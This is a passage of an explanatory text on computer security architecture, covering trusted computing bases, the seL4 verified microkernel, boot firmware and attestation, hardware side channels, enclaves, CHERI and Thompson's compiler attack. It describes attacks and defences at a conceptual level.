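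Most systems on the market were too large to meet the third requirement, and the standard had to grade them as well. It used the term *trusted computing base* for whatever enforced the policy, whether that was a small kernel or the whole operating system. The standard also noted that the base can enforce a policy correctly only if administrators correctly enter settings such as each user's clearance.

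The best-known argument for keeping the trusted base small is *economy of mechanism*, from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Users soon complain about a fault that stops them from working, but a fault that gives them too much access can go unnoticed for years, because in normal use nobody tries to get access they shouldn't have. Finding such faults therefore requires reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.

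Economy of mechanism was one of eight principles. *Complete mediation*, a check on every access to every object, matches the first requirement for a reference monitor, and least privilege limits what each part can do after the check. Two others are that a system should deny access unless someone has granted it, and that its safety should not depend on keeping the design secret. *Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys where one would do, and *least common mechanism* means minimising what all users share. The last is that protection should be easy to use correctly.

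### How much code has to be correct

Processors run code in at least two modes. Code in kernel mode can do anything to the machine, while code in user mode is confined to its own memory and has to request everything else. Linux runs its file systems, network protocols and device drivers in kernel mode, so a flaw in a webcam driver can give an attacker the whole machine. A *microkernel* keeps only a few basic jobs in kernel mode, mainly keeping each process's memory separate, sharing processor time and passing messages. Everything else runs in user mode as separate processes, which serve as compartments.

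*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) puts Linux at 26 million lines of source code. By January 2025, news reports put it at more than 40 million, counting comments and blank lines. No machine runs all of that, because much of it is drivers for hardware the machine doesn't have, but even a small fraction comes to millions of lines.

A hypervisor falls in between. In their 2010 paper on NOVA, a small hypervisor, Steinberg and Kauer estimated the Xen hypervisor at about 100,000 lines. But Xen usually relies on a privileged copy of Linux to manage the other virtual machines and operate the hardware, and they estimated that even a cut-down Linux would add at least 200,000 more. Counting only the hypervisor can therefore make the trusted base look much smaller than it is. The microkernel seL4, by contrast, has about 10,000 lines of verified code.

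Biggs and his co-authors quote estimates of how many faults programs contain per thousand lines. One researcher's average is 6, with 0.5 as his best case. Multiplying these out gives:

| | Lines | Faults at 0.5 per thousand lines | Faults at 6 per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (2018) | 26,000,000 | 13,000 | 156,000 |
| Xen alone (2010) | 100,000 | 50 | 600 |
| A microkernel | 10,000 | 5 | 60 |

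This arithmetic supports only the claim that a larger kernel probably has more faults. It doesn't show how many of them an attacker could use, or how many are in code that the owner's machine runs. The fault density is also a guess for any particular program. When seL4's developers checked their kernel, they and its early users found 160 defects in 8,700 lines of C, or about 18 per thousand lines. The kernel was still in development, so this figure isn't comparable with estimates for released software, but it suggests that skilled developers don't guarantee a low density.

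The last row also shows that being small is not enough. If faults occur independently, a program that averages five faults has less than a 1 per cent chance of having none, and an attacker may need only one. The main benefit of a small kernel is that it is practical to prove it correct.

### What the seL4 proof covers

Researchers at NICTA in Australia completed that proof in 2009. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe it in *seL4* as the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification requires. The seL4 kernel also uses capabilities throughout, so a program must hold a capability for any memory it uses and any program it sends messages to.

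The team described the kernel at three levels of detail:

- The *abstract specification* defines what each request to the kernel should do, without explaining how.
- The *executable specification* adds the data structures and algorithms. The team first wrote this level as a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and software translated the prototype into logic.
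- The C code is the kernel that runs on the machine. Programmers wrote it by hand, because an automatic translation would have been harder to make fast.

The proof connects these levels by *refinement*, which means that a lower level can do only what the level above allows. For example, the abstract specification can allow the kernel to run any ready program, while the executable specification describes how to choose one. If the C code could choose a program that wasn't ready, the proof would fail. Because the levels form a chain, many properties proved of the abstract specification also hold for the C code.

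Most of the work went into proving more than 150 *invariants*, statements that must be true before and after every request. Some concern what happens when the kernel reuses a block of memory, which is safe only if nothing still refers to what was there before. To avoid a slow search of the whole memory for references, seL4 records in a tree which capabilities came from which, and checks whether the capability for that block has any children. The proof shows that this quick check is enough, because any remaining reference would require a capability that appears in the tree as a child.

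People wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never enters an endless loop, and can't give an attacker control through a malformed request. According to the seL4 project, later proofs show that, for some configurations, the kernel prevents programs from changing data, obtaining secrets or interfering with another program's resources without authorisation. On some processors, a further proof connects the C code to the machine code that runs, so the owner no longer has to trust the compiler.

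A proof of this kind is only as good as its specification. Klein and colleagues accept that the code may have exactly the same faults as the specification, but argue that the specification is a third the size of the code and much easier to reason about. Neumann (2004) argues more generally in *Principled Assuredly Trustworthy Composable Architectures* that measures of trustworthiness are meaningful only if the requirements are sufficiently complete and well defined.

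### What the proof cost

The proof is about 200,000 lines long. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, says the whole project took about 25 person-years. Designing and programming the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself.

Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years. They compared this with the cost of certification under the Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book. By an industry rule of thumb, certification at one of the standard's highest levels cost $10,000 a line, or $87 million for seL4, and would not include a proof that the code was correct.

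At a rate of 6 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving 26 million lines correct would take about 18,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be far higher, because every new feature has to preserve the invariants of all the others. AI systems that help write proofs may reduce the effort, but it would still make sense to start with a small kernel.

Of the 160 defects in the C code, early users and programmers adapting it to another processor found 16. The proof revealed the other 144, which ordinary testing had missed. Many were simple typing errors, some serious enough to crash the kernel or let an attacker in.

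Changing a verified kernel can also take a lot of work. Adding a system call that combined several existing ones took a day of programming and less than a week of proof. But adding a new kind of capability, which the kernel creates during a message and deletes after one use, broke assumptions throughout the proof. That change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, or 17 per cent of the original effort. A firm that adds features every month would struggle to keep such a proof up to date, which is another reason to leave as much as possible out of the kernel.

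### What the proof assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the results to hold:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, are correct.
- The hardware works as its description says, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as many network cards, don't overwrite the kernel. A faulty driver could make one do so, and the team says that such drivers need verifying too.
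- For the proof about secrets, programs don't leak information through timing. One program may be able to learn something about another from how long operations take, and the proof does not cover this.

Owners also have to choose a configuration that the proofs cover. Versions for several processor cores and for some kinds of virtual machine have had defects. Even a correct kernel will enforce badly chosen permissions. If a developer gives an untrusted program write access to the payroll program's memory, seL4 allows it to write there. In some configurations, a verified program can set up the capabilities from a written description, but somebody still has to make sure the description is correct.

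These assumptions matter in practice. The seL4 project reports that no verified code has failed to meet its specification since 2009, but that it has found small defects in every unverified part, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. This is the developers' own account, though it is the pattern a sound proof would produce. A separate research team found something similar in CompCert, a verified compiler. In random testing that took about six years of processor time, the team found no case where the version then under development produced wrong code, but it found such cases in every other compiler it tested.

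### The HACMS attacks

The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 against human attackers in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Starting in 2012, the programme put verified software into a small quadcopter and into Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter large enough to carry a pilot. Most of the helicopter's other software remained unverified.

In the summer of 2015, DARPA gave a *red team*, people employed to act as attackers, six weeks with the helicopter's computers. The team began with access to one compartment, so the test assumed a breach from the start. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's first manager, told *Quanta Magazine* in 2016 that the team could not break out of that compartment or disrupt the helicopter's operation. In February 2017, Boeing flew the helicopter while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer.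 *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), by members of the seL4 team, reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

Anderson's panel warned in 1972 that a system's security is still unknown after a hired team fails to break in. The HACMS result is stronger evidence than that, because the kernel already had a proof and the attackers were mainly testing the proof's assumptions and how engineers had set up the system. But a state could spend much longer than six weeks attacking a military helicopter. DARPA also did not give the same attackers a helicopter with the same compartments on an unverified microkernel, so the exercise doesn't show how much of the protection came from the proof and how much from the compartments.

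### Linux's critical flaws, reconsidered

Biggs and colleagues offer a rough way to separate them. They considered all 115 Linux flaws rated critical on the standard severity scale as of late 2017, and assessed what each would have done in a hypothetical operating system built on seL4 with all of Linux's functions. To judge the harm, they imagined a bug-free, security-critical application that needed the network, stored files and the screen. Two of them classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements.

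| Effect of the microkernel design | Share of the 115 flaws |
|---|---|
| Eliminates the flaw, even if nobody has verified the microkernel | 29% |
| Eliminates the flaw only if the microkernel is verified | 11% |
| Reduces the flaw to below critical | 56% |
| Does not reduce it below critical | 4% |

(The second, third and fourth figures follow from the published totals by subtraction.)

A flaw in a driver for wireless USB devices is an example of the first group. A malicious network packet could make the driver copy far too much data into memory. Because the driver runs in the kernel in Linux, the attacker might gain control of the machine. If the driver ran as a separate process, the attacker would gain little beyond its connection to the wireless hardware. A flaw in how Linux managed memory on some Nexus phones belongs to the second group, because a microkernel also has to manage memory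 and could contain the same mistake.

The figures suggest that most of the benefit came from compartments. But the third group, the largest, depends heavily on how people write applications. If an attacker takes over the network software, an application that encrypts and signs its messages loses only its connection, while one that doesn't could also lose its secrets. Biggs and colleagues acknowledge that most existing applications lack such protections, since on Linux they must trust the whole kernel.

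The study also counts the old Linux flaws that a redesign would address but not the new ones it would introduce. Splitting Linux into dozens of processes would create dozens of new interfaces, and the ConfFuzz tests found flaws at nearly every interface they examined. The severity scale gives higher scores to flaws that outsiders can exploit over a network, so the sample probably leaves out many of the flaws that attackers use to escape from a browser's sandbox. All three authors worked in the group that developed seL4. Their result is good evidence that the structure of an operating system matters a great deal, but 96 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction.

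Microkernels have also had a reputation for being slow. IBM lost about $2 billion on one such system in the 1990s, according to Biggs and colleagues. A file system request that needs two switches between user mode and kernel mode in Linux needs four on a microkernel, plus two switches between processes. On later designs, exchanging messages takes roughly 500 to 800 processor cycles, less than a millionth of a second, and most requests take far longer to carry out. The more lasting obstacle is the amount of software already written for Linux and Windows.

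### Every wall depends on something

A compartment cannot enforce its own walls, because an attacker inside it controls everything it does. Something else has to enforce them:

| Compartment | What its walls depend on |
|---|---|
| A network segment | The firewall, and every account that can change its rules |
| OpenSSH's child process | The monitor, the operating system and the hardware |
| A browser's renderer | The main process, the operating system and the hardware |
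| A program on seL4 | The kernel, the hardware, any unverified driver that controls direct access to memory, and the setup of capabilities |

Gernot Heiser, who worked on both seL4 and the study of Linux flaws, makes the same point in his blog post *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (microkerneldude, 2018), where he writes that the operating system that protects the components from one another is "inherently part of the TCB". An owner can put that operating system in a compartment by running it on a hypervisor, but then the isolation depends on the hypervisor. However many compartments the owner adds, nothing contains the lowest layer.

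Building a system like a ship reduces what its owner has to trust outright, and moves some of that trust elsewhere. For example, seL4 leaves decisions about allocating memory to a program outside the kernel. This made the kernel easier to verify, but Klein and colleagues point out that the program is still in the trusted base. It still has to be correct, although it can be verified separately, using what has already been proved about the kernel.

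Moving trust is worthwhile because different applications then depend on different things. On Linux, the payroll program relies on the webcam driver, although it never uses a webcam. On a microkernel, it relies on the kernel and the services it uses. If it encrypts its files before storing them, the storage service can't read them, although it can still delete them. Their secrecy then depends on the process that holds the key and on the kernel, which keeps other processes out of that process's memory.

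In *Design Principles for Security*, Benzel, Irvine and colleagues turn this into a rule for designers that a component must be trustworthy enough for the security that depends on it. A kernel that supports a hundred compartments therefore deserves far more scrutiny than a program inside any one of them. The kernel has the same role as the shared administration server in the earlier network example.

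### Is a small base a single point of failure?

Running every compartment on a single kernel seems to create a risk of common-cause failure, because an attacker who finds one usable flaw in the kernel can open all the compartments.

A large kernel is also a single point of failure and has more flaws, so replacing it with a small one on the same machine doesn't introduce a new weakness. The objection is stronger when an owner uses the better kernel as a reason to rely on it to protect more. Anderson's panel hoped that secure sharing would let the Air Force replace separate computers and cut the cost of running its classified systems by perhaps 20 to 40 per cent.

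Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm keeps five systems on five machines, and attackers have an independent 2 per cent chance of taking each one in a year. The firm moves them into compartments on one machine with a much better kernel, which has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of failing and exposing all five. The expected loss falls from 0.1 systems a year to 0.025, but the chance of losing all five in the same year rises from practically nothing to 0.5 per cent. A firm that could recover from losing one system but not five might sensibly keep the separate machines.

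Designers disagree even in principle about how much to share. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is to share as little as possible, since a shared part can affect everyone who uses it. Benzel and colleagues use the same name for nearly the opposite advice, that components needing the same function should share one implementation, because that leaves less code to check and maintain. They balance it with a separate principle of minimising shared resources. Sharing makes most sense for a part, such as a verified kernel, that somebody has examined thoroughly and that users would otherwise have to replace with worse versions of their own.

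A system can avoid depending on a single kernel by running copies of a service on several different ones and accepting the majority's answer. The student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared flaws, which is a reason for caution, but separately developed operating systems may share fewer. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2014) examined 18 years of published flaws in eleven operating systems and found that several combinations had few in common, though they warned that the database they used has limitations.

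Voting protects the correctness of answers but not the secrecy of data. If all three copies hold the salary file, an attacker can read it by breaking whichever is weakest. If he has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking each kernel, his chance of reading the file is about 14 per cent, almost three times as high as with a single copy. The system also needs a component to count the votes, and an attacker who controls it can ignore the result, though this component can be very small.

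Splitting a secret among several holders solves the problem of secrecy. Adi Shamir described the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as

y = 42 + 5x

and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 47), (2, 52) and (3, 57). Two points determine the line, so any two holders can work out where it crosses the axis. A single point lies on lines that cross the axis at every possible height. (Real systems choose the slope at random and use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that one point reveals nothing at all about the secret.)

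If each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of falling to an attacker, the chance that at least two do is about 0.7 per cent. If 1 of those 5 percentage points comes from a flaw that all three share, the figure rises to about 1.5 per cent. That is still less than a third of the risk with one holder, but most of it comes from the shared flaw. Running the holders on different kernels therefore helps a lot. Diversity doesn't give the attacker an easy target here, because breaking the weakest holder yields only one point, which is useless on its own.

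The secret is exposed again if the holders combine their points on one machine to use it. For digital signatures, they can avoid this with *threshold signing*, in which each holder computes part of the signature and nobody assembles the key. A firm could use this to require two of three machines to approve every software update, a modern form of Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys. An attacker who controlled only one machine's kernel could not sign a malicious update.

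This works because a signature is a single decision that several machines can make together. Protecting memory takes far more decisions, because the processor checks many millions of a program's reads and writes each second against tables that the kernel maintains. Having several machines vote on each check would slow the program enormously. Each holder therefore still relies on its own kernel to protect its share, and even three different kernels may run on processors with the same flaw.

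## Below the operating system: firmware, processors and the supply chain

A program running on a verified kernel can still leak secrets, because the kernel relies on the processor and the boot firmware. An attacker who controls one layer can usually undo the protections in the layers above it. For example, firmware runs before the operating system, so an attacker who controls the firmware can load an altered operating system that gives them access.

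Suppose an application, its operating system and the firmware each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of falling to an attacker (invented figures). Breaking any one of them is enough to get the application's data, so the attacker's chance of getting it is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent a year. If he had to break all three, as with filters on a single path, his chance would be one in a million. Cutting the application's own risk to a tenth would lower the 3 per cent only to about 2.1 per cent, because nearly all the remaining risk is in the other two layers.

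There are exceptions. If a firm encrypts a backup on one machine and stores it on another, an attacker who controls the second machine's firmware can delete the backup but not read it, because the key was never on that machine. Lower layers are also usually harder to reach, since an attacker often has to take over the operating system before he can touch the firmware, though on servers there is often a more direct route.

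### Server management controllers

Most servers have a second, smaller computer on the motherboard, called a *baseboard management controller*, which lets administrators operate the machine remotely. According to Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, one login to it gives access to the keyboard and screen, the power switch, firmware updates and the choice of what to start the server from. The controller works even when the operating system isn't responding. An attacker who logs in can restart the server from their own disc image, so the security software installed on the server never runs.

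Many of these controllers are badly protected. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), the security firm Lava found 36,872 that were reachable from the public internet. About two thirds gave anyone a hash, or scrambled form, of a password without requiring a login. An attacker can test guesses against the hash on his own computers, so the wrong ones never appear in the server's logs.

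Supermicro, which made most of the controllers in the sample, gives each one a random factory password of ten capital letters. That allows 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities, and Lava estimated that eight graphics processors could try them all in an hour. At the same speed, twelve letters would take 28 days and fourteen would take 52 years. Supermicro says it will consider longer passwords.

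HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, presented further flaws in August 2026. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports 123 of them across eight vendors. In runZero's customer data, an attacker could already enter about 12 per cent of the controllers on internal networks without cracking a password, and the new flaws raised that to about a third. Some of the flaws were in OpenBMC, free firmware that several large companies share, so a firm that buys servers from different makers may still have the same flaw in all of them.

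Controllers can also let attackers bypass network segmentation. Software with full control of a server can often communicate with that server's controller through an internal connection. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* describes how an attacker can use this route to reach the management network and then take over other servers' controllers. Those servers may be in separate segments with a firewall between them. Putting the controllers on their own network, as Network World advises, keeps outsiders out but doesn't close this route. An organisation also needs to disable the internal connection where it can and stop controllers from contacting one another.

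In June 2025, CISA for the first time added a controller flaw to its list of flaws under active attack, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, had discovered the flaw. In 2019 it had also shown that malicious controller firmware could stay on a rented server after one customer left and affect the next.

### Verified boot

The usual defence against altered firmware and operating systems is *verified boot*. Each stage of starting up checks a digital signature on the next stage and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong. PCs have had a form of this, Secure Boot, since 2012. The Hacker News' *11 Old Microsoft-Signed Linux UEFI Shims Could Let Attackers Bypass Secure Boot* (2026) sets out the sequence for Linux:

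1. The firmware loads a small program called a *shim* and checks its signature against a Microsoft certificate that came with the machine.
2. The shim checks the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, against a certificate inside the shim from the Linux distributor.
3. The bootloader checks the kernel against the distributor's certificate.

A valid signature shows that someone with an accepted key once approved the file, not that the file is still safe. The security company ESET (2026) found 11 old shims with known flaws that Microsoft had signed and never revoked. An attacker could bring a copy of one to almost any PC that accepted the signing certificate, whatever operating system it ran.

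Microsoft revoked the 11 shims in June 2026. The certificate behind them expired later that month, but TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* explains that expiry does not by itself block a file the certificate has already approved. More such shims may exist. HotHardware's *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years* notes that nobody kept a central record of those signed before 2017.

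An attacker usually needs administrator rights or physical access to the machine to replace a bootloader. The replacement runs below the operating system, so the attacker can switch off security software and survive a reinstallation. Spies used such a program, BlackX, against diplomatic agencies in Central Asia in early 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop*. All the victims had fully updated Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in 2022, but machines still accepted the old, flawed boot programs unless an administrator revoked their certificate by hand, as UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows* reports. Revoking the certificate automatically would have been risky, since doing so can stop old recovery discs from starting.

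A signature check can also cover the wrong part of a file. Supermicro's controllers used a table inside each firmware update to locate the parts the signature covered. Researchers at the security firm Binarly supplied a different table, which directed the check to genuine content while the controller ran their own code. Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes, from January 2025 to January 2026, because Binarly got past the first two (Ivanov, 2026, *Have you patched?*). On one model, the researchers' code ran even with the controller's hardware protection switched on. The final fix for that model is in ordinary controller software, so an attacker who already has full control of the controller may be able to bypass it.

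### Measured boot and remote attestation

*Measured boot* keeps a record of what started, so that another machine can judge it. Before each stage hands over control, it calculates a *hash* of the next stage, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one character of the file changes. It sends this measurement to a security chip, often a TPM (Trusted Platform Module). Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026) gives the rule by which the chip updates its record:

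new value = Hash(old value, measurement)

A toy version shows why this works. Suppose each new value is 7 times the old one plus the measurement, keeping only the last two digits, and the record starts at 0. If the firmware measures 12, the bootloader 5 and the kernel 31, the record goes from 12 to 89 to 54. If an attacker replaces the bootloader with one that measures 6, the record goes from 12 to 90 to 61. The firmware measures the malicious bootloader before running it, so the record includes that measurement before the bootloader can report a false one. The bootloader could still bring the record to 54 by reporting a kernel measurement of 24, but with a real hash, finding such a number is practically impossible.

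*Attestation* lets another machine, the verifier, check the record. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the record, using a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier then checks the signature, the random number (so that nobody can replay an earlier answer) and whether the record matches the value it expects.

That expected value has been the weak point. Every combination of firmware and software versions produces a different record, and Unmitigated Risk points out that nobody built a system for distributing and maintaining the correct values at scale. Most PCs can therefore report what they started, but hardly anyone can check that report against the correct values.

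### Google's Titan chip

Google avoids this problem on its own servers because it chooses all the firmware and software they run. It puts a chip of its own design, Titan, in each server. Google's *Titan hardware chip* explains that each chip receives its identity in a locked factory room with no people inside. The new chip generates a secret and burns it permanently into itself. A provisioning device, which contains another Titan chip, signs the new chip's public key without learning the secret. Google keeps the signed record and later uses it to recognise the chip.

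When a server with a Titan chip powers on:

1. Titan holds the main processor in reset, so that it cannot run anything.
2. Code that the factory fixed permanently in Titan tests the chip's memory and checks the signature on Titan's own firmware.
3. Titan checks the signature on the server's boot firmware and then lets the processor start.
4. Each stage measures the next, up to the operating system.
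5. Titan decrypts the server's *credential*, which it needs to identify itself to Google's other machines, only if the measurements match what Google intended it to run.

Savagaonkar and Porter (2017), in *Titan in depth*, call the result first-instruction integrity, because Google knows what the machine ran from its first instruction onward.

The server must pass another check before it receives any work. According to Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, the service that assigns jobs challenges the server's measuring chips and compares their signed responses with a policy for that machine. If they match, the server gets short-lived credentials for the job. If not, an automatic system tries to reinstall its software. Most failures come from faulty software releases, so Google halts a release when failures rise.

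| What | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Titan's firmware | Google, with an offline key that several people control jointly | Permanent code in Titan |
| The server's boot firmware | Google | Titan |
| A new chip's identity | The provisioning device at the factory | Google's credential system |
| The policy for a machine | Google's management system | The service that assigns jobs |
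| Measurements | The measuring chip | The service that assigns jobs |

In one attack described in MIT's notes, an employee plugs in a rogue server with the right network address, but the server has no chip that Google recognises. In another, a vendor ships a server with firmware that snoops, but the firmware lacks Google's signature.

Google can also retire old software more easily than Microsoft can. When it fixes a flaw in the kernel, it issues each server a new credential that only the fixed version can unlock, and revokes the old one. Google describes a similar scheme for Titan's own firmware, with keys tied to version numbers, so that version 8 can use the keys for versions 1 to 8 but not the key for version 9. A server with an old, validly signed version can still start, but it can't join the other servers. This is easier for Google because it owns its servers and can repair any that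 drop out, while Microsoft's decisions affect millions of machines that belong to other people.

### What a valid attestation leaves unproved

A correct measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. If a kernel contains an unknown vulnerability, every server that runs it will still pass the check. The measurement is also taken at startup, so if an attacker later breaks into the kernel without changing any file, the record stays the same until the server restarts, and possibly afterwards.

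Attestation also doesn't show that the software matches its source code. If an attacker altered Google's build system, Google would sign the resulting software and use its measurement as the expected one. Similarly, a measurement of the corrupted SolarWinds update would have matched the official release. Google acknowledges that attestation is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software, and says it has invested heavily in protecting that infrastructure.

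The verifier also has to trust the security chip, the factory that gave it an identity and the wires around it. Google's threat model includes an attacker who places a device on the connection between the processor and the security chip to get the decrypted credential. Newer designs reduce this risk by building the security chip into the processor.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Even correct software on genuine hardware can leak secrets if the processor doesn't isolate programs as documented. In January 2018, researchers at Google and several universities disclosed two families of such flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. Both arise from *speculative execution*, in which a processor saves time by working ahead on instructions it may not need. If the work isn't needed, the processor discards the results. But it has already copied data into its *cache*, a small store of recently used memory, and a program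 can learn what is there by timing its own reads.

In the Meltdown attack, a program tried to read kernel memory that it had no permission to read. Most Intel processors of the time let the program's next instructions use the secret value before blocking the read. If the value was 42, those instructions fetched item 42 of a list. The processor then discarded their results, but item 42 stayed in the cache, so the attacker could learn the value by checking which item loaded fastest.

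Spectre affected nearly all fast processors and tricked other programs into leaking their own data. Suppose a program checks that a requested item is within a list of 100 before reading it. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the next will be valid too and starts reading before the check finishes. A request for item 5,000 then makes it briefly read memory beyond the list, and the cache can reveal what was there. The program contains no mistake, so testing it or proving its logic correct would not reveal the leak. (The seL4 proofs don't cover such leaks either.)

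Operating systems dealt with Meltdown by hiding nearly all of the kernel's memory while ordinary programs run, which slowed some workloads noticeably. Spectre has no single fix, and researchers have kept finding variants. Chrome turned on site isolation in 2018 partly because of Spectre. A renderer that holds only one site's data has little else to leak, so here a software compartment reduced the damage from a flaw in the hardware below it.

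### Enclaves

An *enclave* is meant to take the operating system out of the trusted base. The processor encrypts a region of memory, blocks all other software from reading it, and signs a statement identifying the code inside. A customer can then send a secret to an enclave on a rented server without, in principle, trusting the company that owns the server. The messaging service Signal uses enclaves to find which of a user's contacts also use Signal, without letting its own staff see the list.

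Intel introduced its SGX enclaves in 2015. Unmitigated Risk explains that SGX was meant for desktop computers, for example to stop a PC's owner from copying a film. Cloud companies then used it on servers where strangers run programs on the same processor and can observe activity in its shared parts. In 2018, an attack related to Meltdown, called Foreshadow, read SGX memory. Newer designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, but they still share caches and other hardware with everyone else on the server.

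Three attacks in autumn 2025 targeted the wires between processor and memory. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, works on DDR5, which the latest servers use. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment for TEE.fail cost under 1,000 dollars. According to an account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attacker must place a small device between a memory module and its slot and must control the operating system's kernel.

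*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports AMD's reply that it planned no fix, because SEV-SNP was not designed to withstand physical attacks. Intel and Nvidia also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, according to an Ars Technica article that Wombatech (2025) reposted.

These requirements rule out a stranger on the internet but not a dishonest employee of the cloud company, who may have both kinds of access and is one of the people customers use enclaves to guard against. TEE.fail can also extract the keys that sign attestations. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key and use it to forge attestations for an unprotected machine until the chipmaker revoked the key. A customer can limit this risk by accepting attestations only from processors that the cloud company has registered in its own data centres, much as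 Google does with Titan, but the customer then has to trust the company's register.

Some attacks need no equipment. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes TDXRay (2026), which monitored cache use to reconstruct what users had typed to an AI model inside a TDX virtual machine, without breaking any encryption. In March 2026, a researcher extracted a root SGX key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors. The key is part of the hardware, so no update can replace it, but Gemini Lake is an old, low-cost line that cloud servers do not use.

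Enclaves are still worth having where the alternative is to trust the server's owner completely. Most attackers who take over an operating system cannot open the server or mount these attacks. But an enclave adds the processor's design, its updatable internal code and the chipmaker's keys to what the customer must trust. In 2025, Google found that AMD's processors checked that internal code with an insecure hash, so an attacker with enough control of a server could load their own code.

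### CHERI

Most attacks on software use flaws in how a program handles memory. CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began developing in 2010, changes the processor to limit the damage from such flaws. It applies capabilities to *pointers*, the numbers a program uses to refer to places in memory. On an ordinary processor, a program can change a pointer to refer to any address, and the processor will try to use it.

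A CHERI pointer carries bounds and permissions as well as an address, which usually doubles its size from 64 to 128 bits. The processor keeps one more bit, the *validity tag*, where programs cannot write to it directly. For example, a program might give its image decoder a pointer that covers 1,000 bytes of memory, from address 5,000 to 5,999, and permits reading and writing but not running the contents as code. If a malicious image makes the decoder write to address 6,000, the processor blocks the write. The decoder can make a narrower pointer from the one it has, but not a wider one. If an attacker overwrites a stored pointer with other numbers, the processor clears the tag and won't accept the result as a pointer.

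Joly, ElSherei and Amar of Microsoft estimated the effect in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020), using the memory flaws reported to the company in 2019:

| Protection | Share of memory flaws stopped |
|---|---|
| CHERI in its default configuration | 31% |
| With automatic clearing of new memory | 43% |
| With software that also stops most uses of memory after a program has released it | 67% |

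The last row assumes that this software would catch 80 per cent of the relevant flaws. The study is based on judgements about past flaws rather than tests against attackers. Stopping a flaw also often means crashing the program, which may be enough for an attacker. CHERI doesn't prevent logic errors, and it doesn't stop Spectre by itself.

Larger pointers take up more memory and cache, so programs run more slowly. Watson and colleagues at Cambridge reported in 2023 that a standard set of programs ran on average about 15 per cent slower on Morello, a prototype from the chip designer Arm. They estimated that a processor designed with the lessons of Morello could reduce the slowdown to 2 or 3 per cent. Since they helped create CHERI, their estimate needs confirmation from a commercial chip.

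Buyers in 2026 have few CHERI products to choose from. Arm made Morello for research and never put it on general sale. Developers can buy Sonata, a circuit board with a reconfigurable chip that imitates a small CHERI processor. In 2024, SCI Semiconductor announced ICENI, a line of CHERI microcontrollers, starting with early access for developers. Codasip has offered the design of a larger CHERI processor for other companies to build into chips. These products suit machines such as industrial controllers, and no CHERI processor is on sale for ordinary laptops, phones or servers.

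CHERI can also separate parts of one program without giving each its own process, which reduces the overhead of small compartments. All the compartments then depend on the processor to check every pointer correctly.

### Thompson's compiler

People who write software also have to trust the tools that build it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described altering a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second change, which inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler would still get another altered compiler.

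Reading source code cannot reveal this attack, and neither can recompiling everything with the same compiler. David A. Wheeler developed a countermeasure, *diverse double-compiling*, which he described in 2005 and in a doctoral dissertation in 2009. It needs a second compiler from somewhere else:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result should behave as the source says, although its machine code will look different.
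2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new copy with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.

If the suspect compiler matches its source, it should be identical to the new copy, because both were built from the same source by compilers that behave the same way. If the suspect contains Thompson's additions, the new copy will lack them and the two will differ. The second compiler can be slow and full of ordinary bugs, as long as it compiles this source correctly and doesn't contain matching malicious code. An attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers, and may not know which second compiler a tester will choose.

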